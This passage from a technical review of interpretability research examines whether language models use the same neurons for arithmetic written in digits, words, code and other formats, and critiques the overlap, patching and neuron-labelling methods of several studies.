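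Loading varies from problem to problem, while the overlap between the top-1% lists gives one value per model and language. The table shows how well overlap predicts which models are accurate, and how well loading predicts which problems a model solves:

| Language | Overlap and accuracy across 13 models | Approximate 95% interval | Models in which loading significantly predicts success | Median correlation across problems |
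|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.34 to 0.92 | 12 of 13 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.04 to 0.86 | 11 of 13 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 0.47 | −0.11 to 0.81 | 9 of 13 | 0.29 |

The intervals come from a standard formula, not from the paper, and treat the models as independent. Since the 13 models come from only six families, the real uncertainty is probably greater. The intervals also overlap too much to tell whether the relationship is stronger in English than in Italian.

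The evidence for individual problems is more consistent. In every combination of model and language with at least 30 correct answers, solved problems had higher loadings on average than unsolved ones. But a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variance in success.

Loading is a sum of linear estimates, so the researchers checked it with exact patching in all 13 models. They gave each model the sign-flipped problem, copied in the digit neurons' activations from the original problem in the same language, and measured how much of the preference this restored. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, patching restored more of the preference on problems that the model solved, and the correlation was significant in 32. Random neurons, matched by layer, predicted success much less well. The correlations from exact patching agreed fairly well with those from attribution scores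 ($r$ = 0.74).

These patches copy activations within one language. They confirm that the digit neurons affect the model's preference more on the problems it solves, but they don't test whether activations from a digit prompt would correct the model's answer to a problem it fails in words.

### Comparison with simpler predictors

In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with two probes and two measures of confidence. They trained the probes on 2,000 separate digit problems to predict success from the model's internal vectors. The measures of confidence were the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer and the entropy of its prediction for the first answer token. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

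The researchers put all five predictors into one regression and divided the explained variance among them:

| Language | Loading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as either probe in every language, and remained significant alongside the other four predictors. But entropy explained more of the variance, especially in Spanish, and is easier to compute. Someone who only wants to predict errors should start with entropy and add loading if the improvement justifies the extra work.

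The comparison with the probes depends on their training data. The researchers trained the probes on correct and incorrect answers in digits, which the probes distinguished very well, but tested them on words. Probes trained on word problems might do better, though they would need correct answers in that format. Loading can be used without correct answers, as long as there is a format in which the model is known to do well.

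In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied other tasks and also found that causally relevant features can predict success under new conditions. They first located the part of a model's state that carries a known intermediate result. They then copied that part from a new prompt into prompts that the model already solved. If the model tended to give the same answer as on the new prompt, they predicted that the answer was correct. On unfamiliar inputs, such as names from another language, this improved a standard measure of prediction quality by an average of 13.84% over earlier methods. Their method requires knowing the intermediate result, which a ranked list of neurons doesn't provide.

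### What the correlations leave open

De Varda and colleagues found that accuracy was near zero at low loadings. As loading increased, accuracy rose, but it also became harder to predict whether the model would be right. They conclude that a model that doesn't use the digit neurons will almost certainly fail, while one that uses them may still fail for other reasons.

Part of this asymmetry follows from the low accuracy in the word format. The typical model solved only 6.8% of the Italian problems, so always predicting failure would be right about 93% of the time. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome is also greatest when the chance of success is 50%. If accuracy rises from 5% at low loadings to 40% at high ones, the uncertainty rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits, even though loading is a useful predictor throughout. In the samples with accuracy fixed at 80%, loading still predicted success, but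 the paper doesn't report whether the asymmetry remained. Plotting accuracy against loading in those samples would show whether low loading still means almost certain failure.

The correlation between overlap and accuracy across models could also arise because errors in Italian make a model's Italian list noisier, which lowers the overlap. Larger models may also be better at Italian and have more similar lists for unrelated reasons. Comparing each overlap with its split-half ceiling would address the noise, and comparing models of similar size would help control for size.

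Within a single model, easier problems may have higher loadings. The dataset includes problems with two or three numbers of two or three digits each, and half require a carry. If loading and accuracy are both higher for short problems without a carry, they will be correlated even if the digit neurons don't affect accuracy. The four other predictors don't directly control for this, so the researcher should also compare problems of the same type.

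The wording of the answers could have a similar effect. The answers to "150 + 3" and "150 − 3" both begin with "one hundred", so the model's preference between them depends on later tokens. The neurons at the end of the prompt can affect those tokens only indirectly, which may lower the loading. Grouping problems by the first token where the two answers differ would show how much this matters.

De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why overlap and accuracy go together or when they should not. Misreading a number could both leave the digit neurons with little influence and cause the wrong answer, so low loading could be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

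Copying activations from digits into words would test this more directly. Suppose a model solves "44 + 22" but fails "forty-four plus twenty-two", and the researcher copies the digit neurons' activations from the first prompt into the second. If the model then writes "66" in digits, the patch has probably carried over the finished answer. If it writes "sixty-six", the patch has carried something the model can express in words, but this could still be the answer itself. Patching from "55 + 22" instead would help to show whether the patch carries the answer or an input to the calculation. At an early enough layer, copying only the representation of 55 should make the model answer "seventy-seven", which it would have to calculate itself.

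## Whether a shared neuron does the same job in each format

Copying activations between formats tests a set of neurons together, so even a successful transfer doesn't show what each neuron contributes. The ranked lists don't show this either, because a neuron is on a format's list if changing its activation changes the answer, regardless of which problems it responds to or which answers it supports.

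Suppose a neuron's output vector raises the logits of the numbers from 150 to 180. In problems written in symbols, the neuron is active when the result is in that range. In word problems, it is active whenever the first operand is above 200, which helps with 226 − 68 = 158 but hurts with 226 − 20 = 206. If it helps more than it hurts on average, the neuron makes the lists for both formats, although it follows a different rule in each.

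A neuron's effect also depends on what else is active. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180 when the model calculates 226 − 68, whether the problem is written in symbols or in words. If the strongest wrong answer in symbols is 58, 158's lead over it grows by 1. If the strongest wrong answer in the word problem is 168, both logits rise by 1 and the lead doesn't change. The neuron has the same activation and output in both formats, but it helps to decide the answer only in symbols.

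### How researchers classify arithmetic neurons

Comparing a neuron's job across formats requires a description of that job. Nikankin and colleagues developed one for problems in symbols. They argue that the models they studied don't carry out a general procedure such as column addition, and haven't memorised every sum. Instead, the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each follow a simple rule and together favour the right answer. The rules are of five types:

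- Range: an operand or the result lies in some interval, such as 150 to 180.
- Remainder: an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder, as even numbers do when divided by 2.
- Digit pattern: a number has certain digits in certain places, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units.
- Identical operands: the two operands are equal.
- Several results: in division only, the neuron supports two to four unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

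Some neurons follow a direct heuristic, responding to a pattern in the problem and raising the logits of matching answers. Others follow an indirect heuristic, responding to one operand and often passing information to later layers instead of supporting particular answers.

To classify a neuron, the researchers check it against every rule:

1. Measure the neuron's activation for all pairs of operands from 0 to 300, with one operator.
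2. If the rule concerns the result, multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer. If the rule concerns an operand, use the activation itself.
3. Count the problems that fit the rule, and call this number $k$.
4. Take the $k$ problems with the highest values from step 2, and calculate what share of them fit the rule.
5. Give the neuron the label if the share reaches 0.6.

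For example, 4,216 subtraction problems with operands from 0 to 300 have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron gets the label for this range if at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 problems have a result in the range. A neuron can get several labels if it passes the test for several rules.

The threshold of 0.6 is much stricter for some rules than for others. Only 9% of the subtraction problems with non-negative results fall in the range from 150 to 180, so a neuron with no preference for that range would score about 0.09. Half of all problems have an even first operand, so a neuron with no preference for even operands would score about 0.5, and one with a slight preference could pass the threshold.

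In Llama-3-8B, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator got at least one label. To test the labels, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with a given label to zero. Accuracy on problems that fit that label's rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on other problems. It didn't fall further partly because several kinds of rule support each answer. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the kinds of rule by looking at activation patterns, so these reflect what people find easy to recognise.

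In a sample of 50 solved and 50 failed problems, the failed problems had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit. The number of matching neurons therefore did not explain the model's errors, so a comparison of formats should also measure how strongly each neuron supports the answer.

### How often the labels agree across formats

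Naganna and colleagues classified their shared neurons separately in symbols, code and word problems. They then merged the detailed labels into 11 families, such as "result range" and "operand modulo". A neuron counted as an exact match if it had the same families in all three formats. The researchers also calculated the Jaccard index between the neuron's families in each pair of formats.

To find the level of agreement expected by chance, they shuffled the families among the neurons within each format. For Llama-3-8B, the main results and the permutation test give these figures:

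| Operator | Exact match | Exact match by chance | Jaccard, main results | Jaccard, permutation test | Jaccard by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.83 | 0.700 | 0.315 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 0.707 | 0.405 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.757 | 0.568 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.67 | 0.488 | 0.183 |

Agreement was far above chance for every operator. For addition, the highest exact-match rate from any shuffle was only 8.7%. On average, just 30.6% of neurons matched exactly, which suggests that most neurons change their job at least partly between formats. But the average Jaccard index was 0.75, which suggests that they mostly keep it.

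The figures differ so much because a neuron can belong to several families. If it has the result range, result remainder and result pattern labels in symbols, but only the first two in code, the Jaccard index is 2/3 and the neuron isn't an exact match. The addition neurons have 2,304 family labels in symbols, or nearly four for each of the 594 neurons that the researchers count as labelled. Some of these labels must be repeats within a family, since the result-pattern family has 808 entries for a shared set of 784 neurons.

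A neuron with several labels may still do only one job. For example, a neuron that responds to every operand from 100 to 199 fits both a range rule and a digit-pattern rule for numbers with a 1 in the hundreds place. It could get both labels for a single response, which would then count twice towards the agreement between formats.

Broad families raise both measures. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 400 to 450 in code belongs to the result-range family in both, so it can count as an exact match. When families are common, largely unrelated neurons can also share labels. For multiplication, shuffled labels had a Jaccard index of 0.568, so chance accounts for much of the observed 0.757. If the index is rescaled so that chance is 0 and complete agreement is 1, it is 0.44 for multiplication, 0.51 for subtraction, 0.56 for addition and 0.37 for division.

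Shuffling doesn't correct for another source of agreement. For rules about the result, the classification multiplies the activation by logits from the neuron's output vector, which is the same in every format. If a neuron had a constant positive activation, its output vector alone would determine the label, and it would get the same result label in symbols, code and word problems even though it responded to nothing in the problem. Shuffling gives each neuron the labels of another neuron with a different output vector, which removes this agreement along with any real agreement, so it can't separate the two. The problem could be large, because about 79% of the addition labels in symbols concern the result. A better control would keep each neuron's output vector, combine it with a different neuron's activations and repeat the classification.

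### Which neurons the averages include

The two sets of Jaccard figures in the table come from the same neurons and labels, yet for addition one is 0.83 and the other is 0.700. Naganna and colleagues don't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the main results leave out neurons without a full set of labels, while the permutation test includes them.

The results fit this explanation well. The gap is widest for division, where only 424 of 768 shared neurons count as labelled, and it disappears for multiplication, where all 733 do. For addition, the 190 neurons outside the labelled group would need an average index of about 0.29 to lower the overall figure to 0.700. A neuron with labels in only two of the three formats would score close to that, because two of its three comparisons would involve an empty set and count as zero. The same calculation gives an average index between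 0.2 and 0.3 for addition, subtraction and division in all three Llama models.

The exact-match rates also seem to cover only labelled neurons. The 53.9% rate for addition matches 320 of the 594 labelled neurons, but no whole number out of all 784 shared neurons rounds to 53.9%. Exact matches make up about 41% of all shared neurons for addition, 22% for subtraction, 20% for multiplication and 14% for division, or 24% on average. A neuron without a label may still do the same job in every format, but the classification gives no evidence that it does.

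Researchers could avoid labels by recording each shared neuron's activation on the same few thousand operand pairs in every format, then calculating the correlation between formats. Each neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron with the same activation for the same problem adds the same vector to the residual stream. Correlation ignores scale, so a neuron that is exactly half as active on every word problem would still have a correlation of 1, and the average size of the activation needs a separate comparison. The correlation between two templates within one format would give the highest correlation to expect between formats.

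### Different components with the same function

Formats can also use different components for the same job, in which case the overlap between their component lists understates how much the formats share. Nikankin and colleagues tested this most clearly, by swapping components between text and image versions of the same tasks. They ranked attention heads and MLP neurons by integrated gradients, with five steps between the two prompts. For each task and format, they kept the smallest set that reached 80% faithfulness. On average, this was 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, and the two sets had only 18% in common.

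The overlap was close to zero at the positions that hold the text or image itself, where the swap failed. But the swaps at the question and the last position worked well, even though the overlap there was also limited.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components do similar work at these positions. The swap doesn't fully prove this, because it exchanges whole sets, including the components they share. If the shared components include the strongest ones, they could account for most of the remaining faithfulness. This explanation is more likely at the last position, where the overlap was about three times as large as at the question. Removing the shared components from both sets and swapping only the rest would show whether the different components do similar work.

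Naganna and colleagues could run the same test on arithmetic by retaining the neurons found only on the code list and testing them on problems written in symbols. A high score would mean that neurons outside the intersection can also do the job. The remaining 75% or so of each list would then be partly interchangeable and not specific to one format.

### Prompting styles, languages and separate models

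Researchers have made similar comparisons for other kinds of format, but they select components in such different ways that the overlaps can't be compared directly. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* compares instructions with worked examples. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) compares languages. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares text models with models that also process images.

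| Formats | Components | Basis for selection | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images in one model | Attention heads and MLP neurons | Estimated effect on the answer | 18% |
| Instructions and examples | Attention heads | Words that the head's output resembles | 73% |
| English and Russian | Entries of the residual stream | Difference in activation | 10% |
| English and Chinese | Entries of the residual stream | Difference in activation | 2% |
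| A text model and a vision-language model | Rows and columns of weight matrices | Change in the output embedding after removal | 74.5% |

Only the first row uses a ranking based on the answer, as the two arithmetic studies do.

The prompting study selects a head if its output, translated into words, describes the task. For a question about capital cities, one of those words might be "cities". In at least 10% of the prompts, at least one of the head's top ten words must match a prepared list. A head counts as shared only if it passes this test in both styles, so the selection rule itself makes a shared head likely to have similar outputs in both.

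Patching gives more independent evidence. The researchers averaged the heads' activations over prompts in one style and copied them, scaled up, into a prompt such as "Japan:" that doesn't mention the task. Activations from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, while activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not, so the shared heads seem to carry the same information in both styles. But the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so other components must account for much of the performance on some tasks. Earlier research on a different kind of task representation, known as function vectors, found mostly separate heads for the two styles.

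Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected the 1% of units in the residual stream whose activations differ most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, such as sentences in which the verb does or doesn't agree with its subject. In Gemma-3-4B, the lists for agreement in English and Russian shared 10% of their units on average, compared with 1% expected by chance. Two lists made from separate halves of the same set of sentences shared 83% in English and 66% in Russian, so noise can't explain most of the gap between 10% and full overlap. But the Russian agreement lists also shared about 5% to 6% of their units with English lists for other kinds of grammar, so only part of the overlap is specific to agreement.

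The 2% overlap between English and Chinese came mainly from agreement between nouns and their measure words. The two kinds of Chinese pronoun agreement overlapped no more with English agreement than with other English grammar. Across 57 languages, units for subject–verb agreement overlapped more when the languages had similar syntax (a rank correlation of 0.46). This is compatible with de Varda's ordering for arithmetic, where digits share more with English than with Italian, but it concerns similarity between languages rather than between digits and a language.

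These overlaps are limited evidence about function because the study's activation ranking uses absolute values. A unit that rises to +3 in English and falls to −3 in Russian therefore gets the same score in both. Disabling the top units for each kind of English grammar did lower accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units, though the average for individual models ranged from 0.8 to 20.9. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested how much performance on agreement depends on the shared units.

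Cui and colleagues select a unit if removing it changes the model's output embedding by at least a set amount on every prompt, although they call the selected units "top-activated" neurons. This is a causal test, but it doesn't measure whether the change affects the answer. Their "neurons" are single rows or columns of weight matrices, including attention matrices. Most of the shared ones belong to the attention keys, and few are neurons in the sense used for arithmetic.

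The 74.5% is the Jaccard index between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which share 4,703 of the 6,312 units in either model's list. The models have a common language backbone, so units with the same number correspond. Removing the shared units reduced accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, to 0.0 in three models, while removing random units reduced it less. This shows that the models depend on these units, but not that the units do mathematics. Many MathVista questions are multiple choice, so guessing would score above zero. A score of zero suggests that the models could no longer give usable answers.

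### Single neurons or directions

All these comparisons assume that particular components perform a given function. A model may instead represent something as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of values across many neurons or entries of the residual stream. Two formats could then share the direction even though their top-k sets differ.

Suppose 1,000 neurons have the same output vector, and each contributes about 0.01 to the answer in both formats, with small variations that are independent between formats. The top 100 neurons in one format would include only about 10 of the top 100 in the other, the same as by chance. Yet together the neurons would add almost the same vector to the residual stream in both formats, so later layers would receive the same information.

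Conversely, the lists can match perfectly even when the two activation patterns are at right angles to each other. This happens, for example, if two neurons have activations of 3 and 3 in one format and 3 and −3 in the other.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues mention this limitation of their own method, which examines each entry of the residual stream separately. The objection is stronger for these entries than for MLP neurons. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so individual neurons are real steps in its calculation. The residual stream has no equivalent step that acts on each entry separately.

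An advantage of neurons is that their layer and index are fixed before anyone looks at the prompts, so researchers can compare the same neuron across formats without fitting anything. A fitted direction may work much worse on new examples, as one of the directions in Hindupur and colleagues' number comparison did. A search with enough freedom could also find a direction that seems to work in both formats even though the model doesn't normally use it in either.

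This defence covers only the definition of a neuron. Choosing the top 200 still depends on the prompts, so the choice can overfit just as a direction can. Some directions also need very little fitting. Researchers can average an MLP block's output over prompts with one property, such as results from 150 to 180, and subtract the average over other prompts. They get one vector for symbols and another for words. If the two vectors have a cosine similarity close to 1 but the neuron lists barely overlap, the formats probably share a representation that single-neuron rankings miss. Patching the direction from one format into the other, on new problems, would show whether the model uses it.
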